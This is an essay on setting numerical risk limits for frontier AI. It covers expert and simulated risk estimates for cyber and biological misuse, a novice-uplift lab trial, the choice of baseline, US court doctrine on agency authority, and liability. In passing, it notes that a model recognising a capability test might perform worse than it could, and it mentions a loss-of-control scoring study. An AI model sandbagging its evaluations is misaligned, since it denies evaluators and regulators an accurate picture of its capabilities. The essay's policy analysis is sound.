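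The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because an attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Analysts have to estimate the chance of each step given success in the earlier ones, since a group skilled enough for one step is more likely to manage the next. Some steps can be completed by more than one route, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that counting only one understates the risk. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give the attacker a 19% chance of completing the step.

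To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, the analysts choose tests of a model's abilities and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could pass those tests. A computer then draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total. Ziosi and colleagues describe another method, adapted from aerospace and nuclear safety, in which analysts work forwards from a model's capabilities to possible harms and backwards from each harm to the capabilities it requires. They say risk modelling for frontier AI is at an early stage compared with those industries.

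### What nine cyber models achieved

Murray and colleagues modelled cyberattack scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. They based their estimates of risk without AI on data from past attacks and reviews by specialists. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and even that required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons.

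For the other eight scenarios, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. This made the work affordable, but a regulator could hardly let a developer's own model estimate the risk from that developer's products.

AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their estimates also had narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from the method.

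On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for each step, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. When these probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A difference that large is enough to change whether the pathogen model would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

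The larger problem is that nobody has tested either group's answers against events. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link scores on these tests to changes in real attacks, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, so they estimate risk before safeguards. They also assume that defenders don't respond. The models estimate average yearly losses, but a limit on catastrophes needs the chance that one event will exceed a given size, which depends on rare extremes that experts find hard to judge.

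A model of cyber risk also goes out of date quickly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that past data soon lose their value because attackers adapt to new defences. A regulator would have to keep revising its estimates, perhaps while a developer was disputing the previous ones.

### When a rough estimate is enough

Some decisions would stay the same even if the risk estimate were far off. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. It starts from cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and estimates the added harm at $67.9 billion a year. It compares this with a benchmark of $1 billion, the amount in SB 53.

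The figures are proportional to total losses, so even the lowest total, $100 billion, would imply about $13.6 billion in added harm from public access, more than 13 times the benchmark. The calculation ignores AI's help to defenders, but removing three quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing would still leave $30.7 billion.

The answer is less clear if the developer gives access only to vetted customers. The estimated harm is then below $1 billion on the central assumptions, but within a factor of two of $1 billion if cybercrime losses are near the top of their range. To meet the benchmark, vetting and other safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. No audit has shown that any company's safeguards achieve this.

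Even the finding on public access has two weaknesses. The range covers only total losses, while the researchers assumed the number of extra attacks and their chances of success for illustration. The benchmark also fits a catastrophic-risk limit poorly, because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small ones. The example still shows how a regulator could make a defensible decision without a precise estimate, as long as the remaining assumptions held up.

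The paper also proposes a trigger that doesn't depend on dollar figures. Developers would need stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten trials and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while earlier models never did. Ten trials leave a wide margin of error, so two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Models also do better with more computing power, so a regulator would have to fix both the number of trials and the computing power allowed in advance.

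### A trial in a biology laboratory

Cyber analysts can at least compare their estimates with a large record of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that nobody can observe how often sophisticated biological attacks are attempted, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. It therefore describes the evidence a biological threshold would need but does not set one.

Researchers can measure part of one input to a risk estimate, the help a model gives a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use leading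 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers who judged success didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

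Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI might therefore have more than doubled a beginner's chance of success, or reduced it by about a quarter. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison, which found no significant benefit.

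The width of that interval matters for a limit. Suppose an attacker in the pathogen example has a 2% chance of success without AI, and the trial's ratio applies to the whole attack. The second assumption is a big one, because the ratio comes from single laboratory tasks. As before, there is one attempt every five years, and the safeguards stop nine in ten.

| Effect of AI on the chance of success | Change in the attacker's chance | Added yearly risk with safeguards |
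|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | Down 0.52 percentage points | None |
| 1.42 times | Up 0.84 points | About 1 in 6,000 |
| 2.62 times | Up 3.24 points | About 1 in 1,500 |

Better evidence on this one input could change the finding from no added risk to a risk well above a limit of 1 in 10,000. The table treats the other inputs as certain, although they are also uncertain.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that scores on a virology test rose from about 41% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, compared with about 22% for human experts. Higher scores don't necessarily mean more help in a laboratory. Models already outperformed experts on such tests when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, and participants still struggled to get correct genetic sequences from them. But the newer scores are a good reason not to treat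 the trial's result as an upper limit for later models.

In its own trials, Anthropic set a warning level at twice the performance of people without AI. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, and then Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The published figures had no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and the warning level of 2 may be noise. A model that recognised the test might also have performed worse than it could.

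Estimates are weaker still for loss of control, where there is no human attacker to study. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a score for how close a model is to the conditions under which people could lose control of it. In contained simulations, the score correlated with loss-of-control risk at 0.57. The score could help testers decide which models to examine first, but it doesn't give a yearly probability to compare with a limit.

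### The choice of baseline

Two teams that agreed on all the data could still reach different verdicts if they measured marginal risk from different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' baselines included human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 3% with a rival's current model and 3.2% with the new model. With the usual safeguards, the new model adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,200 compared with the 2021 tools, but only 1 in 25,000 compared with the rival's model. It would therefore exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the baseline were the 2021 tools, but not if it were the rival's model.

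If the baseline moves with every release, ten successive models could each pass by adding a risk of 1 in 25,000, and together they would add 1 in 2,500. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe. Applied to AI, that principle would allow no increase in risk.

A regulator could stop this drift by tying the baseline to a fixed date. OpenAI's biological threshold already compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline gets harder to measure as AI spreads. Hong and colleagues had to block AI models on the laboratory's devices and network, and four people in the group meant to work without AI still reported using it occasionally for help with the study.

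Even a perfect estimate of each risk wouldn't settle whether a model is acceptable overall. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies usually judge each risk separately in their frameworks and seldom explain how to combine the risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. They also report that companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory guidance calls for. A government that wanted to enforce a limit would have to specify the baseline, the safety margin and the method of combining risks, as well as the numerical limit.

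### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Many researchers, including Koessler and colleagues, conclude that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to support a binding limit. If equally competent experts can produce estimates that differ tenfold, whether a developer meets the limit may depend on which experts it hires, and a court may not uphold a penalty based on their guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can make an uncertain estimate look precise.

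Others draw the opposite conclusion, that whoever creates a danger nobody can measure well should leave a margin and prove that it is large enough. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, the regulator could require an estimate of 1 in 100,000, so that the true risk would meet the limit even in the worst case. The pathogen model's safeguards would then have to stop 99.5% of misuse attempts instead of 95%. If the developer paid for research that cut the possible error to a factor of three, the regulator could accept an estimate of about 1 in 30,000, and the safeguards would have to stop 98.3%.

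The two sides disagree only about models whose estimated risk is close enough to the limit that an error could change the result. Suppose the limit is again 1 in 10,000 and estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. A model with an estimated risk above 1 in 1,000 is then over the limit, and one below 1 in 100,000 is under it, even with the largest error. For models in between, including the pathogen model at 1 in 5,000, the regulator has to choose between sometimes holding back a safe model and sometimes allowing a dangerous one, depending on how bad it considers each mistake.

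Requiring a margin means somebody has to decide how wrong an estimate could be, and experts are unreliable judges of that. Murray and colleagues found that some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should, while others hardly did. The regulator would do better to base the margin on how much independent teams' estimates differ, although the teams could all make the same mistake.

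The harm from a biological attack may have no clear upper bound. If so, no developer could prove that its safety margin was large enough, and requiring that proof would in effect ban any model that might help an attacker. Some people would accept that, but they should defend it as a ban rather than a numerical limit, and justify the harm to medical research.

The case against a binding limit is also incomplete, because a developer's board has to rely on the same weak estimates when it decides to release a model, and those estimates don't show that the release is safe. Weak estimates are a reason to use simpler rules, such as capability thresholds or required safeguards, but they don't show that companies should write those rules.

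### What evidence would decide

The quickest test would be to give several independent teams the same model, data and baseline and compare their estimates. If they usually agreed within a factor of two or three, a limit with a modest margin would be enforceable. If they still differed tenfold after seeing each other's reasoning, the limit should stay advisory, except where the estimates were all clearly above or below it.

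The teams could agree on an estimate and still be wrong, so they should also predict events that happen often enough to test their accuracy. They could forecast the number of ransomware attacks on small companies next year, or how often users will get past a new model's safeguards, and then check the forecasts against incident reports. Accurate forecasts would strengthen the case for a binding limit on cyber risk, but would give less support to one on biological risk, because methods that predict frequent crimes well could still fail on attacks that have hardly ever happened.

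Larger trials would help there. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. By the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly 20 times as many as in that trial. Testing each step separately would require fewer people, because more of them succeed at a single step than at the whole task. Developers would have to repeat the trials as models improved, which would be expensive, but companies that spend billions on training could afford it.

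The results of that spending would be the best guide to whether developers should have to prove safety. If a few years of trials and forecasts reduced the error from tenfold to threefold, the requirement would have produced the evidence needed to enforce a limit. If the error hardly changed, the requirement would mostly be keeping models off the market, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted that.

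## Whether US law lets an agency fix the acceptable risk

Any US agency that made developers prove safety, or enforced a limit on risk, would soon have to defend its rule in court. US agencies can do only what Congress has authorised by statute, and a company that objects to a rule can ask federal judges to strike it down. The judges check whether a statute covers what the agency is doing, whether the agency has kept within the statute's limits, and whether its reasons fit the evidence. A rule can fail on any of these points even if everyone agrees that the danger is real.

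### Whether an old statute would be enough

Congress has not yet passed any of its pending bills on catastrophic AI risk, so an agency that acted today would have to rely on a law written for something else. The Supreme Court made that approach much harder in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used a clause about the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to push the electricity industry away from coal. The Court held that an agency claiming such a far-reaching power must point to clear authorisation from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine.

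Chief Justice John Roberts listed similar cases in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In one, the Court held that the power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not let officials cancel $430 billion of student debt. In another, the power to ensure safe working conditions did not let the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. In *Learning Resources* itself, the Court held by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports does not authorise tariffs. Roberts thought it telling that no president had used the law for tariffs in half a century, and he refused to make an exception for emergencies. A president who declared AI an emergency would face the same objection.

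Only two other Justices joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine, while three more reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous, but this probably overstates the change for a domestic AI rule. All three dissenters had joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and the main dissent in the tariff case argued for an exception for foreign affairs. Those three, along with Roberts and the two Justices who joined him, may therefore still apply the doctrine to an agency that regulates American companies at home, which would make a majority of six.

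From 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court recognised that Congress can leave a judgement to an agency, for instance by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge would therefore decide whether an AI model is a "consumer product", but the agency could still largely decide how much risk is "unreasonable" if Congress has given it that decision.

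None of the obvious existing statutes fits the pathogen example well. OSHA protects people at work, and most victims of an attack would not be the developer's employees. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against an "unreasonable risk of injury", but its statute covers "articles" sold for consumers' use, a term that does not easily describe a model running on a company's servers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices that cause, or are "likely to cause", substantial injury to consumers, but a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 would not usually be called likely. A court might stretch one of these laws to cover a particular harm, but an agency that set a general limit on catastrophic risk from AI would be claiming the kind of large new power that the Supreme Court has told agencies not to look for in old statutes.

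### How much Congress has to decide itself

A new statute would solve that problem but raise another. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which cannot simply hand it to others. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. FDLI, an association of food and drug lawyers, calls the test quite permissive and notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935.

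*Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) is the closest precedent for AI. Congress had told EPA to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. Business groups objected that Congress hadn't specified how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court upheld the law and said it had never required Congress to specify this, even for sweeping programmes. Congress can therefore let an agency choose the acceptable risk, as long as it says what the agency must protect and how far to go in protecting it.

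The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 law makes telephone companies pay into a fund for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, but sets no maximum payment. Three dissenting Justices thought a law that raises money needed a rate or a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six, replied that the word "sufficient" in the law already limited the payments, because the agency could collect no more than the programme needed. She added that a numerical limit can be worthless, since a law letting the agency collect up to $5 trillion would hardly restrain it.

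The same is true of risk. A statute that let an agency choose any limit between 1 in 10 and 1 in a trillion a year would give almost no guidance, despite its numbers. A statute would give far more guidance if it named the dangers, defined a catastrophe by its death toll and specified how the agency should treat benefits and uncertainty, even if it set no numerical limit. Kagan added that Congress must provide more guidance when an agency's decisions could affect the whole economy, as decisions about frontier AI may well do.

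In the same case, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate the telephone payments because the agency appoints the company's board, reviews its figures and has the final say. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for their competitors. A law that has private assessors judge AI models would therefore be safest if a public official could overrule the assessors. A law that bound the agency to an evaluator's idea of "significant" risk would be harder to defend.

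### What courts have made of "safe"

American courts have ruled directly on acceptable risk, most famously in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Benzene can cause leukaemia, and OSHA had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and that it should therefore set the lowest limit industry could manage. The Court struck down the rule. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people don't call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers at significant risk.

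The U.S. Supreme Court faulted OSHA mainly for failing to make that finding. An industry witness had estimated that current exposure caused at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is a risk of death of about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, so OSHA might have argued that even the industry's estimate showed a significant risk. Instead, it said that it could not quantify the benefits precisely and so had to choose the most protective level. An AI agency that wrote "no level of catastrophic risk is safe" and set its limit as low as developers could bear would make the same mistake, unless Congress had told it to set the limit that way.

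Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't "significant", but that a reasonable person might well think a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour is. OSHA has since treated 1 in 1,000 over a working life as a benchmark. However, only three of the nine Justices joined that part of the opinion, and Stevens said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

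These examples would cause problems for an AI regulator, because both give the risk to one person. The pathogen model's average of 0.2 deaths a year, spread evenly over 340 million Americans, is a risk of 1 in 1.7 billion each, which is smaller than the risk from Stevens's glass of water. A developer's lawyers could argue that the model poses no significant risk to anybody. The agency could reply that a catastrophe differs from scattered deaths, but its legal position would be much stronger if Congress had defined the risk in terms of the total harm from one event.

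The opinion lets regulators act under more uncertainty than its reputation suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden of proof on OSHA, but Stevens required the agency to show only that a significant risk was more likely than not. Suppose Congress has defined any yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 as significant, and the pathogen model's true risk is as likely to be above 1 in 5,000 as below it. The true risk is then more likely than not to exceed 1 in 10,000, even though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Stevens also let the agency use cautious assumptions supported by "a body of reputable scientific thought," even at the risk of too much protection. He noted that Congress had sometimes required industry to prove that a substance was safe, and nothing in the case would stop Congress from putting that burden on AI developers.

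Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote Stevens needed, would have let an agency rely on the weight of expert opinion instead of a number if the record showed that no known method could produce a reasonable estimate. This would help a government that preferred a public hazard scale to a numeric limit. But the agency would first have to show that the estimates were too poor to use, and a developer could try to refute that showing with its own risk model.

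Justice William Rehnquist voted against OSHA for a different reason. He thought Congress had to decide for itself whether to disregard a statistical possibility of future deaths because preventing them would cost too much, and that it had improperly left this choice to the Secretary of Labor. No other Justice joined his opinion. It is still the clearest legal version of the argument that elected representatives should decide what risk is acceptable, and that argument counts against an appointed agency as much as against a company board.

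### Costs, margins and "adequate protection"

In 1987, a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide how much risk was acceptable. The D.C. Circuit did so in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, usually called the Vinyl Chloride case. The Clean Air Act then required EPA to limit dangerous pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". Vinyl chloride causes cancer, and EPA could identify no harmless dose, so it based the limit on what factories' technology could achieve at reasonable cost. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the judges held that EPA had improperly considered cost and feasibility when it determined the safe level.

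The court also rejected the argument of the environmental group that sued, which was that EPA must allow no dose if none is harmless. The court reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk. It told EPA to decide first what risk to health was acceptable, without considering cost. EPA could then add a margin of safety to allow for incomplete science, and could consider cost and technology in doing so. In a 1978 ruling that the case-law website Syfert quotes, the same court admitted that the task called for "knowledge of that which is unknown", but held that Congress had ordered the agency to proceed.

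In 1989, when the Clean Air Act set no numerical limit on risk, EPA decided that it would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of at most about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. Congress kept this approach when it amended the Act the following year. It also wrote into the Act that EPA must revisit its rules if the most exposed person's risk is still 1 in a million or more after the first round of controls. These rules are better precedents for the legal power to set a risk level than for the practical task of setting one for frontier AI, because they concern cancer from factories whose emissions inspectors can measure.

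Nuclear law gives the NRC still more room, because it requires "adequate protection" without defining it. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate, but could when requiring more than that. Two years later the court refused to make the NRC define the phrase with an objective standard and let it judge case by case. A similar phrase in an AI statute would give officials great freedom, and they might never have to reveal how much risk they were accepting. Legislators who wanted the level to be public would have to require the agency to state it.

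### Reasons, evidence and cost

A court can still strike down a rule that passes all these tests if the agency explained it badly. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), regulators had required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, and a new administration cancelled the requirement because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The Supreme Court found that the agency had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead. An agency must consider the important aspects of a problem, including the obvious alternatives, and connect its decision to the facts it has found.

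An AI agency that blocked the pathogen model would therefore have to explain why narrower measures, such as restricting the model to vetted customers, were not enough. If one team of experts put the risk at 1 in 5,000 and another at 1 in 50,000, the agency could choose the higher estimate as long as it considered the lower one.

Judges defer more to agencies on predictions that nobody can check. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the NRC had assumed, in licensing reactors, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactivity into the environment, while acknowledging that this was uncertain. The Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own expertise "at the frontiers of science". An AI agency could expect similar treatment if it had real technical staff and published its uncertainties,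 but could not count on it if it copied its estimates from a developer or a campaign group.

Even if courts defer to an agency's general rule, the agency may not be able to punish anyone for breaking it. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* notes that the Court has also curbed agencies' use of in-house judges. In the main case, *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties from them for securities fraud. If that right extended to AI safety rules, the government might have to convince a jury that a model's risk was 1 in 5,000 when the limit was 1 in 10,000.

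An agency may also have to consider what its rule would cost. Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and a White House office reviews the results. Some statutes forbid an agency to consider cost, as the Court held in *Whitman*. When a statute does not address cost, judges increasingly expect the agency to consider it. Justice Powell took this view in the Benzene case, where he would have struck down any standard whose cost was wholly disproportionate to its benefits.

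A catastrophic-risk limit does poorly in a standard cost-benefit analysis. If a rule costs developers $500 million a year and the agency values a life at $10 million, the rule has to prevent an average of 50 deaths a year to break even. Removing all the risk from the pathogen model would prevent an average of 0.2 deaths a year. To justify the rule, the agency would need 250 such models or would have to rely on larger disasters. A 1 in 5,000 annual chance of an attack that kills 250,000 people also averages 50 deaths a year. But the evidence for attacks on that scale is the weakest, so the economic case for the rule would rest on its most speculative estimate. Congress could avoid this problem by telling the agency to give extra weight to very large losses or to set the limit without regard to cost.

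### Whether a model is speech

Developers may also argue that a limit violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Cato Institute contends that people use AI for a vast range of expression, and that a president with loosely defined powers could punish a company whose model seemed "too woke" or spread supposed misinformation. It points out that no current statute restricts government action to the riskier uses of AI.

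Older law gives the argument some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption software on his website without an export licence. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A limit on how much a model helps somebody make a pathogen mainly concerns what the model does, so it would be far easier to defend than a rule about the model's political opinions. The law on chatbots is unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

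A licensing system is the most vulnerable, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court held that the censor had to prove its case and that a court had to rule promptly. If judges saw the release of a model as publication, they might reject an approval scheme that makes the developer prove safety. The argument that release is publication would be strongest for open-weight models, which developers do publish, and weaker for models that companies rent out, which look more like a service. Clear criteria, deadlines and a quick appeal would make a licensing scheme easier to defend for either kind of model.

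### Who controls the agency

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the president fire them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. Voting six to three, the Court held that officials who exercise executive power must be removable by the president at will, and it overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the agency's commissioners.

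The ruling leaves open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is different. The same day, the Court ruled that the administration had fired a Federal Reserve governor without first letting her argue her case, as *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains. Congress could hardly copy the Federal Reserve for AI, because the possible exception rests on a tradition that goes back to the country's first national banks, and an AI regulator would make and enforce rules just as the FTC does.

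An agency that fixes the acceptable risk would answer to the president, but firing its officials wouldn't cancel their rule. In *State Farm*, a new administration lost because it tried to drop a safety rule without good reasons, and the same law would apply to a president who wanted a laxer AI limit. The president could still tell the agency not to enforce the limit, which courts rarely prevent. A limit written by Congress would be even harder to change, because the president would need a new law.

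### Three ways to write the law

The table compares a law in which Congress writes the limit, a law that forbids "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and leaves the rest to an agency, and an attempt to act without a new law.

| Draft | Who picks the level | Challenge most likely to succeed | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress writes the number | Congress | The agency has misjudged a particular model's risk | A method of calculation that the agency prescribes for everyone |
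| Congress writes "no unreasonable catastrophic risk" | Agency | The agency hasn't shown that the risk is unreasonable, or has ignored a milder measure | A definition based on total harm, with a list of factors to weigh |
| Agency uses old powers | Agency or president | The statute doesn't cover the model or the conduct | A new statute |

The first draft is the safest in court. Congress doesn't have to give reasons or show its evidence, so nobody could challenge a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the ground that the committee had picked it almost at random. The draft also leaves little to delegate to an agency. But an agency couldn't relax the limit if it proved foolish. In 1960 Congress banned colour additives that cause cancer in people or animals, with no exception for tiny risks. When officials tried to allow two dyes with estimated lifetime risks of 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion, the D.C.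 Circuit stopped them in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Congress could avoid this problem by letting the agency adjust the AI limit within a stated range.

The second draft would very probably survive a constitutional challenge, given *Whitman* and *Consumers' Research*. Its weak point is the work the agency would have to do afterwards. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 used almost the same words, "unreasonable risk", for chemicals. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, whose dangers are far better documented than those of AI. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because EPA hadn't properly considered less burdensome measures, as the statute required. Because AI models change every few months, a similar delay and defeat would amount to having no limit. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 so that EPA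 considers cost only when it chooses the remedy, not when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. An AI bill could start from the 2016 version.

The third draft is the most vulnerable to legal challenge because it relies on a power that Congress never granted. Better evidence can save a rule that an agency has explained badly, but it can't make up for missing authority. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic closely resembled this draft. From 12 June 2026, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, and the department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls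 suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog gives reasons to doubt that the order fitted the export rules. The answer a user receives may count as a "release" of technology, but the order was aimed at the models themselves, which stay on the company's servers. The department has previously said that potential access isn't a release. The essay also considers whether officials could instead have put the models on the department's list of controlled items. That might repair the legal basis, but export law would still be a poor tool for a general risk limit because it concerns foreign countries and foreign nationals, and the pathogen model's attacker could be an American in the United States.

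The order also came with little explanation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about a narrow way of bypassing one model's safeguards and had given the company no detailed written support for their position. A Commerce official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). This would be a serious weakness under ordinary administrative law, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of that law. A company can therefore argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that its reasons were poor.

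The draft with the weakest legal basis is therefore also the quickest to use and, for at least a few weeks, the hardest to resist. The major questions doctrine might not help a developer much here either, because the three dissenters in the tariff case would relax it for foreign affairs and three other Justices didn't rely on it. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

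The EU AI Act expressly gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, so the Commission has less need to improvise. A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, which check that the Commission gave reasons, made no obvious error and went no further than necessary. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), those courts upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists disagreed about the danger. They held that EU institutions could decide what risk was unacceptable for society if they had a proper scientific assessment and weren't acting on pure conjecture. But the Act doesn't set a risk level, so a developer might learn what the Commission considers intolerable only when it receives a decision against its model.

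## What government approval does to liability

An agency's decision can also affect lawsuits after a catastrophe. Suppose regulators accept the pathogen model's yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, and a year later somebody uses the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people. The victims' families sue, and the developer argues that regulators knew about the risk and authorised it. If judges accept that defence, the families get nothing, and every developer with an approved model has one less reason to be careful.

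A few more invented details show who pays under different rules. At $10 million a life, the deaths are a $10 billion loss. The developer can raise $6 billion, including its insurance. Its engineers knew of an extra filter that would have halved the risk for $200,000 a year, but the company didn't install it because the agency hadn't required it. The developer would also argue that a criminal carried out the attack. Courts haven't settled how far that argument protects AI companies, but in this example it fails.

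### Compliance as evidence

In most US states, complying with a safety regulation is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but not a complete defence. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, treats regulations as minimum standards that a reasonable company would sometimes exceed.

Judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent, a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. The filter would have cut the yearly risk of a $10 billion loss from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year (0.0001 × $10 billion), five times the filter's cost. A jury could therefore find the developer negligent even if 1 in 5,000 was a tolerable risk. The agency decided only that the model was safe enough to release, while the jury has to decide whether the developer left out a precaution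 that a careful company would have taken. The approval would be much stronger evidence for the developer if the agency had considered the filter and found it unnecessary.

### How approval becomes a shield

Most injury law is state law, but Congress can displace it, which lawyers call preemption. A 1976 statute bars states from adding their own safety "requirements" for medical devices to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that a jury's verdict would be such a requirement, so the patient couldn't argue that a device approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a safer design. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that breaks the FDA's own rules.

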